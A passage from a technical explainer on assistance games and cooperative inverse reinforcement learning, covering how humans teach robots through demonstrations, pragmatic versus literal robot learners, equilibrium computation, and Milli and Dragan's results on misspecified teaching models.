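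The result also doesn't depend on the robot expecting a perfect expert. Suppose it expects a Boltzmann-rational human with a temperature of 1. Two staples are then weaker evidence, so its average estimate of θ after seeing them is about 0.35 rather than 0.25. But it still expects more points from 90 staples (about 58) than from the mixture (50). The robot responds to all three of the human's choices as before, so the human's best response doesn't change.

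The benefit in this example is small, however, because for most values of θ the human who teaches does exactly what the expert would do. Averaged over all values of θ, an expert and the robot together earn 69 points, while a human who teaches and the robot earn about 69.3.

She also has to give up some immediate reward to teach, except when θ is exactly ½. In other games she can teach without giving up any reward, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls "zero-cost pedagogy". In the block-building example, somebody who wants one block at the side and one on top can place either first without losing reward. Starting with the top one reveals her goal, because that move would be a mistake for the other shape. Crossing a dry lawn is another way to teach without losing reward.

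### What the theorem implies about people

The theorem proves that games like this exist, but not how common they are or how often and how strongly real people depart from expert behaviour in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will teach, but this also assumes that people notice the incentive and can work out how to act on it.

The experiments on human teachers only partly support this assumption. The people who took risky jumps to teach a partner made the same kind of trade as the human at θ = 0.49. But most demonstrators in Sumers and colleagues' game just played well, although they had even less to lose by teaching.

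One possible reason is that the calculation is hard. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, points out that a person who wants to teach optimally has to consider how the robot learns as well as how to do the task. It suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate the task about as well as they can. The human in the office-supplies game has three options and knows exactly how the robot will respond to each. Someone guiding a robot arm has far more options and probably doesn't know how the robot will respond to any of them.

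Hadfield-Menell's thesis acknowledges that game theory doesn't predict people perfectly, and he told AXRP that he sees equilibrium calculations mainly as a way to find the limits of communication. If the best possible pair of policies still leaves the robot unsure about something the human wants, better teaching won't solve the problem, and the robot needs more interaction or information before anyone relies on it. But he also described people adapting to a learner. He can give robots more useful training data because he knows what mistakes they are likely to make, and some people avoid clicking on things so that a recommender system won't show them more of the same.

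The best way to teach in the game can also be one that hardly anyone would attempt. Suppose a robot watches a person move through a maze, and she doesn't care what happens in the maze itself. Instead of solving it, she might do best to use left and right turns as a binary code for what she wants. A robot that knew the code could learn almost anything from her this way, but one that used a different code might do the opposite of what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell contrasts this with doing the task well, which conveys less but relies only on the fairly safe assumption that people tend to do what they want.

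### A rule for instructive demonstrations

In a game with three options for each player, one can find the human's best response by trying every option. For longer tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule that applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to various landmarks, with θ as the list of weights. The feature counts φ(τ) are the total amounts of each feature along a path τ, so the path's reward is φ(τ) · θ.

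Their robot looks for rewards under which it would expect to see the feature counts in the demonstration. The human can therefore work backwards. She first calculates φ_θ, the average feature counts that the robot would expect from someone with her true reward. She then chooses the path that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is her own reward during the demonstration. The second penalizes the squared distance between the feature counts of her demonstration and those the robot would expect. The weight η sets the size of this penalty. At η = 0, she demonstrates as an expert would.

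An expert's path can differ from what the robot expects, which is an average over many paths, some of them imperfect. For example, a person might have ten minutes to divide between two places, A, where each minute is worth 1 point, and B, where each minute is worth 0.8. An expert spends all ten minutes at A. A robot that expects a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1, choosing afresh each minute, would predict 5.5 minutes at A and 4.5 at B. When it sees ten minutes at A and none at B, it infers that A is far better than B, and no finite difference in value would fit the demonstration exactly.

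Under the rule with η = 0.1, she spends six minutes at A and four at B, which loses her 0.8 points during the demonstration. The robot now infers that a minute at A is worth about 0.4 points more than a minute at B. The true difference is 0.2, but the robot has still learned that B is nearly as good as A.

The human cares about regret, which is the reward the robot will lose by acting on its estimate instead of the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the squared distance as a substitute because regret takes too long to compute for every possible path.

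### The navigation experiment

They tested the rule in simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The features are 3 or 10 smooth bumps centred on different points of the grid, each with a weight between −1 and 1, so some areas add reward and others subtract it. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward increases.

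For each number of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and compared an expert's demonstration with an instructive one for each set. They chose η beforehand by cross-validation. In one example, the grid has two attractive areas. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward is much closer to the truth.

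The thesis gives the averages. Lower numbers are better on all three measures.

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted behaviour (KL divergence) | 5.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The KL divergence measures how much the behaviour expected under the inferred reward differs from that expected under the true reward. The instructive demonstrations did significantly better on every measure. With 3 features, they nearly eliminated the robot's regret. With 10 features, they cut it by almost three quarters, although the inferred reward was only slightly closer to the true one. Apparently, one demonstration can teach the robot enough to act well without determining all ten weights.

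These are large gains, but the simulated teacher has advantages a person would lack. She knows her own weights exactly, knows which algorithm the robot uses, and can calculate what the robot expects. Also, the three measures cover only what the robot learned and how well it then performed. They don't subtract the reward she gave up during the demonstration, which counts in the game, so the table doesn't show the net benefit of teaching.

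### How much skill the robot should expect

In maximum-entropy IRL, the parameter λ (the inverse of the temperature τ) sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ while the human kept using the instructive rule, and found that the robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ.

The example of the two places shows why. A is always worth 1 point a minute, and the table gives how many of the ten minutes the robot would expect the person to spend at A for three possible values of B.

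| What the robot expects | B is worth 0.8 | B is worth 0 | B is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices (λ = 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Many mistakes (λ = 1) | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Few mistakes (λ = 10) | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| No mistakes (λ without limit) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A robot that expects random choices predicts the same behaviour whatever B is worth, so it can learn nothing from a demonstration. The same is true of a robot that expects perfect choices, because a perfect person would spend all her time at A in every case. Only a robot that expects some mistakes predicts different behaviour for each value of B, so the human can show it how much B is worth.

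A designer might therefore want the robot to expect more mistakes than the person makes. This helps when many rewards share the same best path, as on the navigation grid. On the lawn, a person who never errs would behave differently depending on whether crossing is allowed or forbidden, so expecting errors only makes a crossing weaker evidence that it is allowed.

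## Computing how human and robot should act together

Longer games are harder to solve than the office-supplies game because each player keeps adjusting to the other. The robot acts on its belief about the reward, so the human has to estimate that belief to choose well. To interpret her choice, the robot has to consider her estimate. She then has to consider what the robot thinks her estimate is, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls this an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The players can avoid it by agreeing on their policies in advance, or by each using a correct model of the other.

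### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human and robot agree in advance on how each will act. In general, the time needed to find the best policies for players who share a payoff but know different things can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the players' knowledge differs only in the human's reward parameter θ.

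A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her θ. Because the coordinator wrote the list, he knows what each action reveals about θ, and he updates his belief by Bayes' rule.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent in which part of the state is hidden. Each state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| states. The human and robot don't need a real coordinator, because they can each compute the solution beforehand and follow their own part. Both can also work out the robot's belief from what they have both seen, which ends the regress. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that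 the players can act optimally with policies that depend only on the world state and the robot's belief, plus θ in the human's case.

The difficulty is the number of options the coordinator has at each step:

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

A_H and A_R are the human's and robot's sets of actions. In the lawn example, the human has two actions and there are two possible rewards, so she has four possible decision rules. She can cross in both cases, take the pavement in both cases, cross only if grass is allowed, or cross only if it is forbidden. With ten possible rewards there would be 1,024 rules, and the coordinator would have to pair each one with every robot action.

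The reduction also assumes that the human never errs and that the two players have settled on the same solution before they start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding the best pair of policies is not the same as solving the problem for a real robot, which can't count on either assumption holding.

### An equilibrium with a human who makes mistakes

Fisac and colleagues replace the perfectly rational human with a Boltzmann-rational one. They take the idea of a fixed point from Shafto and colleagues, but the human in their model tries to increase the shared reward rather than the learner's belief in the truth.

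In each turn, the human sees the robot's action a_R before choosing her own action a_H. The robot's belief is b, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect from a combination of actions. Four equations describe the solution.

The human favours actions that are good for the pair:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The coefficient β is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot updates its belief by assuming that she chooses in this way:

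b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

It picks the action with the highest expected value, averaged over what she might want and what she might do:

π_R(s, b) = the a_R that maximises Σ Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) × π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Finally, a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting later, ties the other three together:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × expected Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_R(s′, b′); θ)

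The human is pedagogic because Q depends on the robot's next belief b′ and what the robot will do with that belief. The robot is pragmatic because it updates its belief using her policy π_H, which takes the robot's learning into account.

The equations are circular because Q depends on the robot's next belief, which depends on how the human chooses, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and look for a consistent solution at each step.

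In the lawn example, one can find such a solution by guessing and checking. Suppose the robot makes one delivery after the human's walk. Her stepping on forbidden grass loses 2 points, and the robot's short cut across the lawn earns 1 point if grass is allowed and loses 2 if it isn't. One guess is that the robot will cross if she does and otherwise keep to the pavement. Her crossing then leads to a total of 1 point if grass is allowed and −4 if it is forbidden, while her keeping to the pavement leads to 0 either way. With β = 1, she crosses with probability 0.73 if grass is allowed and 0.02 if it is forbidden.

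A robot that expects this assigns probability 0.98 to grass being allowed after seeing her cross it, and 0.21 after seeing her stay on the pavement. It should cross only if that probability is above ⅔, so it crosses in the first case and not in the second. This matches the guess, so the solution is consistent. A literal learner would assign probabilities of 0.81 and 0.36. The pragmatic robot learns more because the human chooses her route with the robot's delivery in mind as well as her own walk.

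She can do this calculation only if she knows what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can infer it from the robot's behaviour and treat any error in her estimate as part of the noise in her choices.

### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tried the solution in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a human and a robot make a meal and only the human knows the recipe. The ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both cooks can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. They earn a reward only if they make the right meal.

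In one example, the human wants soup, which contains puréed tomatoes and no spinach, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad, which contains chopped tomatoes and spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew which meal she wanted. Someone who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so the robot learns little from her waiting. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants salad to add the spinach herself, because that would show the robot which meal she wants. When she doesn't, it concludes that she wants soup. She takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one makes the soup.

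With four recipes, all equally likely at first, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each pair would make the right meal.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Human never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human and literal robot (IRL) | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Both pairs do badly at β = 1. The right meal is worth only 1 point, so the human is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose an action that guarantees it as one that rules it out. At β = 5, that ratio can reach 148. A pedagogic human with β = 2.5 working with a pragmatic robot does about as well as a literal human who never errs working with a literal robot.

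These are simulated humans, and in each column the robot has an accurate model of the human it works with. The 97% is therefore what the method achieves if people behave as the equations say. The table also changes both players at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. (Malik and colleagues later mixed the pairs, with results that belong to the next section.)

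### Working out the human's choice instead of searching for it

The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it considers every decision rule. Malik and colleagues showed that a planner can avoid nearly all of this search by using the fact that the human knows θ.

Their method plans backwards from the end of the game. A plan for the robot specifies what it does now and which plan it will follow next after each possible action of the human. The planner stores the value of every later plan for every world state and every θ. Once it considers a particular plan for the robot, it can therefore look up what each human action would lead to if she had a given θ, and pick the best. It does this for one θ at a time:

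value of the plan at (s, θ) = reward + γ × max over a_H of the expected value, at (s′, θ), of the plan that follows a_H

Suppose the robot on the lawn plans to cross only if the human does. She does best to cross if grass is allowed and to take the pavement if it is forbidden. Comparing her two actions once for each possible reward gives the right decision rule without a search through all four possible rules. With ten possible rewards, this takes ten comparisons instead of a search through 1,024 rules.

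At each step, the planner now searches over only the robot's own actions, A_R. Malik and colleagues prove that this cuts the time and memory needed per step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ| and that the result is still optimal. They can also allow for human mistakes by replacing the maximum with an average over the human's likely choices. The human doesn't have to be Boltzmann-rational, as long as her action probabilities depend on the action values.

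They timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients, in which each player can add one ingredient or do nothing at each step.

| Recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method is about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. It scales less well with the number of ingredients, because the robot's plan needs a branch for each thing the human might do, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of branches. Going from two ingredients to three raised the modified method's time to five seconds, while the standard method did not finish within two hours.

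For larger games, Malik and colleagues added the same shortcut to two approximate solvers. One of them, a tree search that samples possible futures, solved games with six and seven ingredients, where the standard version failed. In a second task, human and robot took turns steering a Mars rover around a five-by-five grid to collect four rocks. The adapted search found the best policy within two hours when each player could take two steps per turn. This is a big improvement, but the method is still far from handling a real kitchen. POMDPs remain hard to solve even with fewer decision rules. Fisac and colleagues note that they are PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

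### Competing conventions

Waiting signals soup in ChefWorld, but in one of Malik and colleagues' games it signals a sandwich. The sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while the soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot begins with meat. In the computed solution, the human then adds tomato if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting is a sensible signal for a sandwich because the two cooks can add at most four units in two turns, and the soup needs all four. If the players never erred, adding bread would have worked too, as long as the robot took it to mean a sandwich. The solution had to use one signal or the other, and a person might have chosen differently.

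Fisac and colleagues illustrate the problem with two buttons. The human presses a blue or a red button, and the robot then picks up a blue or a red object. Most people would press blue to ask for the blue object. But if the human thinks the robot will take blue to mean red, she should press blue when she wants the red object, and the robot is then right to interpret it that way. Both conventions satisfy the equations and earn the same reward, so the equations don't determine which one people would use.

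A convention can persist even when another would be better. Suppose the robot on the lawn makes ten deliveries and crosses the lawn only if the human has taken the *pavement*. If grass is allowed, she takes the pavement and the robot's deliveries earn 10 points. If grass is forbidden, she steps on it and loses 2 points, because otherwise the robot would cross and lose 20. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. With β = 1 and both cases equally likely, the pair earns about 4 points on average, compared with about 5 under the natural convention. A solver that looks for the best pair of policies would reject this convention but could still choose the reversed buttons.

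People often settle such matters by all choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will have to take focal points into account, but they don't include them in their equations.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the literal human as the focal point. Its algorithm starts with how she would act, works out what a literal robot would conclude, and finds the human's best response to that robot. The real robot is then set to expect this response, and the algorithm stops after that one round. In the lawn example with ten deliveries, this leads to the natural convention, because a literal human is more likely to cross when grass is allowed.

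One round is enough when the teaching human's best actions for different goals don't overlap and teaching doesn't reduce her reward. Her first action then reveals the goal, and from there the pair can do as well as if the robot had always known it. These conditions hold for a dry lawn but not for a muddy one. The algorithm checks them and runs in time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|, without the exponential factor.

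The buttons don't meet them either. Pressing a button does nothing by itself, so a literal human has no reason to prefer blue or red, whatever she wants. A literal robot therefore learns nothing from her choice, which means the teaching human has no reason to prefer one either. The method can only strengthen a signal that ordinary behaviour already contains.

It may also need a human who is implausibly precise. Suppose the robot in the block-building example initially gives a 1% probability to the shape with both new blocks at the side. A human who wants the other shape should put her block on top, so that a block at the side can signal the unlikely shape. But the robot already expects her shape and will probably complete it whatever she does. If the literal robot she imagines has a temperature of 1, she prefers the top by only about 0.02 points out of a possible 2. If she also has a temperature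 of 1, she will choose the side almost half the time, so a block there will tell the robot very little about which shape she wants.

A human and a robot could also learn a convention by playing many times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many short rounds in which the human's preference may change from one round to the next. Unlike in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after each round. The assistant's policy gives one response to each human action, so the human can choose the action whose response suits her current preference. Her algorithm plans a good policy for the assistant together with her own way of using it. It changes this plan only rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn by trial and error how to respond to each of her actions.

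Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) without prior agreement, and roughly as T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into policies for the assistant. If each round is worth at most 1 point, the shortfalls after 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 100 points respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

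With the code, the human literally teaches, by spelling out a new policy action by action. It is hard to imagine anybody doing this by hand, as with the binary code in the maze. The proofs concern two programs that follow the prescribed algorithms, and don't predict what people will do.

### Teaching in a game with 10^400 goals

The largest assistance game that anyone had at least approximately solved by 2025 is the Minecraft house-building task in *AssistanceZero*. By the paper's count, the task has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. No planner could write out a decision rule for that many goals, or even compute the human's best action for each one.

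*AssistanceZero* avoids the regress by fixing the human's policy first, so the assistant only needs a best response to it. The assistant learns this response by practising with a simulated human. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action from what has happened so far, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated human trained to imitate people, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of a standard reinforcement learning method built about 7%.

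Real people also needed significantly fewer actions when they built with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers.

This system allows for almost no deliberate teaching. In its formal model, the human's choice depends on the state of the building and on her goal, but not on what the assistant believes, so she can't stop demonstrating once the assistant has understood. The paper cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but in their result the policy can also depend on the robot's belief.

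The training data may still include some teaching. The simulated human used to train the final assistant combines planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, and in half of these an experienced player was helping. If the builders did anything to make themselves clear to that helper, the simulated human may have copied it. This approach is better than solving for an equilibrium in one respect, because the assistant learns to interpret people's real habits rather than a convention that a solver happened to find. But it can't prepare the assistant for people who change how they build once they see how it learns.

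Participants were most impressed by the assistant's ability to learn from corrections. When it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two of them, it broke the others itself. A literal human would also break those blocks, because removing a wrong block earns a point, so the corrections may not have been meant as teaching. The paper also lists an understanding of "pragmatic communication" among the assistant's abilities, but its main measures, ratings and counts of actions, don't show whether anyone placed or broke a block in order to tell the assistant something.

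## What happens when the robot is wrong about being taught

Most of the simulated robots so far have had a correct model of the person they work with. A robot in somebody's kitchen may not, and it can be wrong in two ways. It may mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching and infer too much from it, or mistake teaching for ordinary behaviour and miss part of the lesson. In the lawn example, a pragmatic learner that sees a literal human take the pavement becomes too sure that grass is forbidden, while a literal learner that sees a teacher do the same isn't sure enough.

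Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer for a robot that doesn't know whether a person is teaching it. They proved that in any common-payoff game, a literal learner paired with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic learner paired with a literal human. They also tested both learners on routes from real people, and the literal learner did no worse even when people were trying to teach.

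### Ranking the four pairs

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a human policy H and a robot policy R earn together. It can be the reward from the task or a measure of how accurately the robot infers what the human wants. The subscript 0 marks the literal human and the literal learner, and 1 marks the pedagogic human and the pragmatic learner. Each policy builds on the one before:

- H₀ is the literal human's policy.
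- R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀.
- H₁ is an *improving response* to R₀, which means that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
- R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁.

Milli and Dragan's claim is that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot policy earns more with her, and R₀ is one of the others. Hence U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
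2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀. Hence U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't earn more with her. Hence U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof doesn't use states, demonstrations or Bayes' rule, so it covers every common-payoff game. The same steps also work for any two neighbouring levels of the hierarchy, even if the lower one isn't literal. For example, the lower level could be a learner that expects a teacher, and the upper level a learner that expects a teacher who expects the first learner.

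Milli and Dragan require only that the human improve, because they think it unrealistic to demand a best response, which would mean finding the most informative demonstration every time. An improving response can include any mistakes, as long as she and the literal learner do at least as well as they would have if she had ignored the learner.

This is a weak condition, but a teacher can fail it. Milli and Dragan's own example of a pedagogic human is a teacher who chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the belief in the truth it would give a literal learner (α = 1 in the earlier sections). Suppose that people who want tea or coffee reach for the right pot 98% of the time and otherwise look out of the window. A literal learner that guesses at random when it sees someone look out of the window is right about the drink 99% of the time. The teacher knows that reaching for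 the right pot would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth and that looking out of the window would give it a belief of ½, so she looks out of the window a third of the time. The learner is then right only 83% of the time. With α = 10, she would hardly ever look out of the window, and the condition would hold again.

### A better worst case, but by how much?

If the human may be either literal or pedagogic, the worst outcome for a literal learner is U(H₀, R₀), and the worst for a pragmatic learner is U(H₀, R₁), which is no higher. A designer who cares only about the worst case should therefore choose the literal learner. But a designer who cares about the average also needs to know how large the gaps between outcomes are, which the ranking doesn't determine.

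Suppose the robot on the lawn makes one delivery after the person's walk. If it takes a short cut over the grass, it gains 4 points if grass is allowed and loses 1.5 if not. Taking the pavement earns nothing. The example uses the version without errors, leaves out any time or effort the walk takes, and gives each hypothesis a prior of ½. The pedagogic human is the teacher with α = 1, who crosses the grass three times in four when it is allowed.

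The robot should take the short cut if it gives "allowed" a probability above 3/11, or about 0.27. If the human crosses the grass, both learners are certain that it is allowed and take the short cut. If the human walks on the pavement, the literal learner gives "allowed" a probability of ⅓ and still takes the short cut, while the pragmatic learner gives it 1/5 and doesn't. The literal learner therefore always crosses and earns (4 − 1.5)/2 = 1.25 points on average. The pragmatic learner crosses only if the human did. When grass is allowed, the teacher crosses ¾ of the time and the literal human crosses half the time. The pragmatic learner therefore earns an average of ½ × ¾ × 4 = 1.5 points with the teacher and ½ × ½ × 4 = 1 point with the literal human.

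| | Pragmatic learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Literal human | 1.0 | 1.25 |

If p is the probability that the human is pedagogic, the pragmatic learner earns 1.5p + 1.0(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 1.25 only when p is above ½. In general, let G be what pragmatic inference gains with a pedagogic human and L what it loses with a literal one:

G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)

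L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)

Pragmatic inference does better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L).

The ranking guarantees only that G and L are not negative. A small change to the lawn moves the threshold almost all the way from one end of its range to the other.

| Points lost on forbidden grass | Literal learner, with either human | Pragmatic learner with a teacher | Pragmatic learner with a literal human | Pragmatic learner is better if p is above |
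|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the loss is below 1 point or above 2, both learners make the same choices, so the designer can pick either. The threshold also depends on the quality of the teaching. With a loss of 1.5 points and a teacher who always crosses when she is allowed to, the pragmatic learner earns 2 points with her, and the threshold falls from ½ to ¼.

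The bottom row also shows why Milli and Dragan's summary, that misspecification is worse one way than the other, needs careful reading. The ranking holds, since the literal learner with a teacher earns 1.05 and the pragmatic learner with a literal human earns 1.0. But treating the teacher as literal loses 0.45 points, while treating the literal human as a teacher loses only 0.05. The two mismatched pairs contain different people, and a pair with a teacher has an advantage before the robot interprets anything. Since a designer can choose the robot but usually not the person, the useful comparison is between two robots with the same person.

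The ranking also requires each robot to be a best response for the payoff being measured, which is easy to overlook when the payoff is the quality of the inference. If we score learners by the average probability they give to the truth, then on the lawn with a literal human, the literal learner scores 0.67 and the pragmatic learner 0.70, the opposite of what the ranking predicts. This score rewards overconfidence. The best response to the literal human would be to conclude with certainty after every walk on the pavement that grass is forbidden, which scores 0.75. Neither learner does that, so the proof doesn't apply. If we instead count how often each learner's likelier hypothesis is correct, the two learners tie, because on the lawn they always favour the same hypothesis.

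The ranking makes no prediction about Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' simulated robot arms either, because neither their "pragmatic" learner nor their literal one is a best response to any kind of demonstrator.

### Two learners and the routes of real people

Real people needn't behave like either of the two models, so Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured grid in 2016. Some routes came from people who were teaching, and others from people who were only doing the task. From each route, the learners had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one. Milli and Dragan treated the combination a learner rated most probable as its guess and counted how often the guess was right. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

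The literal learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational walker, while the pragmatic learner assumed a teacher who plans over a literal learner's beliefs. For both models, Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found in 2018 to best match people's demonstrations. The pragmatic learner therefore had a model of teaching that psychologists had already fitted to people on the same task, which is more help than a robot would normally have.

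From the most accurate pair to the least, the order was:

1. literal learner, people who were teaching;
2. pragmatic learner, people who were teaching;
3. literal learner, people who were only doing the task;
4. pragmatic learner, people who were only doing the task.

The theory predicts that the pragmatic learner will do best when people teach, but here it came second. The difference between the top two pairs was not statistically significant. The two mismatched pairs, first and last in the list, differed significantly and in the direction the theory predicts, although that difference includes the benefit of having a teacher.

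Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not the human is teaching. For people who teach, a statistically insignificant difference doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In the test, a learner built to exploit teaching got no detectable advantage from real teachers, even though its model fitted them about as well as any then available. That alone counts against pragmatic inference, because its worst case is worse than that of literal inference, and a designer would accept this only in return for some advantage.

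People's teaching made the literal learner more accurate, so on the whole they gave an improving response, as the ranking requires. The only surprise was in the robot's half of the theory, where the best response to a model of a teacher was not the best response to real teachers.

This evidence comes from one dataset of about 60 people, all using the same kind of grid, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply. Counting correct guesses also ignores how sure the robot was and how serious its mistakes would be. A robot that gives the right combination a probability of 0.3, and every other combination less, gets the same score as a robot that is certain of the right one.

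Some evidence favors pragmatic inference. Some of Ho and colleagues' human observers were told that a walker was communicating when she had only been doing the task. This made them like a pragmatic learner with a literal human, yet they showed no sign of the harm that the ranking allows for. Perhaps people apply pragmatic reasoning more cautiously than the algorithm does. On the jumper grid, too, Ho and colleagues' simulated pragmatic learner gained more from teachers than their literal one did. It is still unclear whether pragmatic inference fails on people's demonstrations in general or only with this model on this grid.

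### Teachers who are sometimes literal

When Milli and Dragan replaced people's routes with routes generated from the teaching model, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one, as the theory requires. The trouble must therefore come from some difference between the model and the people. They used the ranking of payoffs to propose one possible difference, that some of the "teachers" were really acting literally. The pragmatic learner should then lose more than the literal learner, because the literal learner's two payoffs lie between the pragmatic learner's two. On the lawn, the literal learner earns 1.25 points with either kind of human, while the pragmatic learner earns 1.5 with a teaching human and 1 with a literal one.

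The literal model described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the teaching model did. Of the people who were supposed to be teaching, only 70.0% fitted the teaching model better. With about 30 people in each group, sampling error alone would allow a true figure for the teachers anywhere between roughly 52% and 83%. Some of the misfits may also be classification errors, since the method misclassified about 10% of the non-teachers. If it misclassifies teachers equally often, about three quarters of them were really teaching. Either way, a sizeable minority of the people who were instructed and paid to teach apparently produced routes that look like ordinary behaviour.

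Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which 70% of the demonstrations came from the teaching model and the rest from the literal one. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

They also tried a version in which a single person switches between the two ways of acting from step to step:

P(action) = w × P_teacher(action) + (1 − w) × P_literal(action)

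When Milli and Dragan assumed that everyone had the same w, a value of 0.5 best fitted the teachers' routes. The pragmatic learner was still 97% accurate when they simulated everyone at that value. But the best values for individuals differed widely and tended to cluster in two groups, and accuracy fell to 90% again when they simulated each person with their own value. So most of the loss in accuracy came from the variation between people, and tuning the robot to the average teacher would not have prevented it.

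Even mixtures with w = 0.01 or w = 0.99 described the teachers far better than either pure model. Both models therefore seem to give an extremely low probability to some steps that people actually take, because a mixture that is 99% one model could not otherwise fit so much better than that model alone. For example, if the teaching model gives a step a chance of one in a million and the literal model gives it one in five, mixing in 1% of the literal model raises the step's probability about two thousandfold. If a learner multiplies probabilities along a route, one such step can outweigh all the others.

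The teachers were sometimes literal, but that explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic learner would still have outperformed the literal one, but with real teachers it didn't. People must also depart from the teaching model in ways that neither mixture includes, and Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer a literal learner.

The paper doesn't identify the causes, but one may be that people forget things. A literal learner expects people to miss colours that are out of their way, so someone who means to teach but overlooks cyan, or gets bored before reaching it, will mislead a pragmatic learner more. An experiment could test this by asking teachers afterwards what they had meant to show.

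### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

The natural remedy is a more accurate model of the human. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the teachers' routes much better than the pure teaching model, and it identified the colours no more accurately. (The next section takes up learners that stay uncertain about what kind of human they have.)

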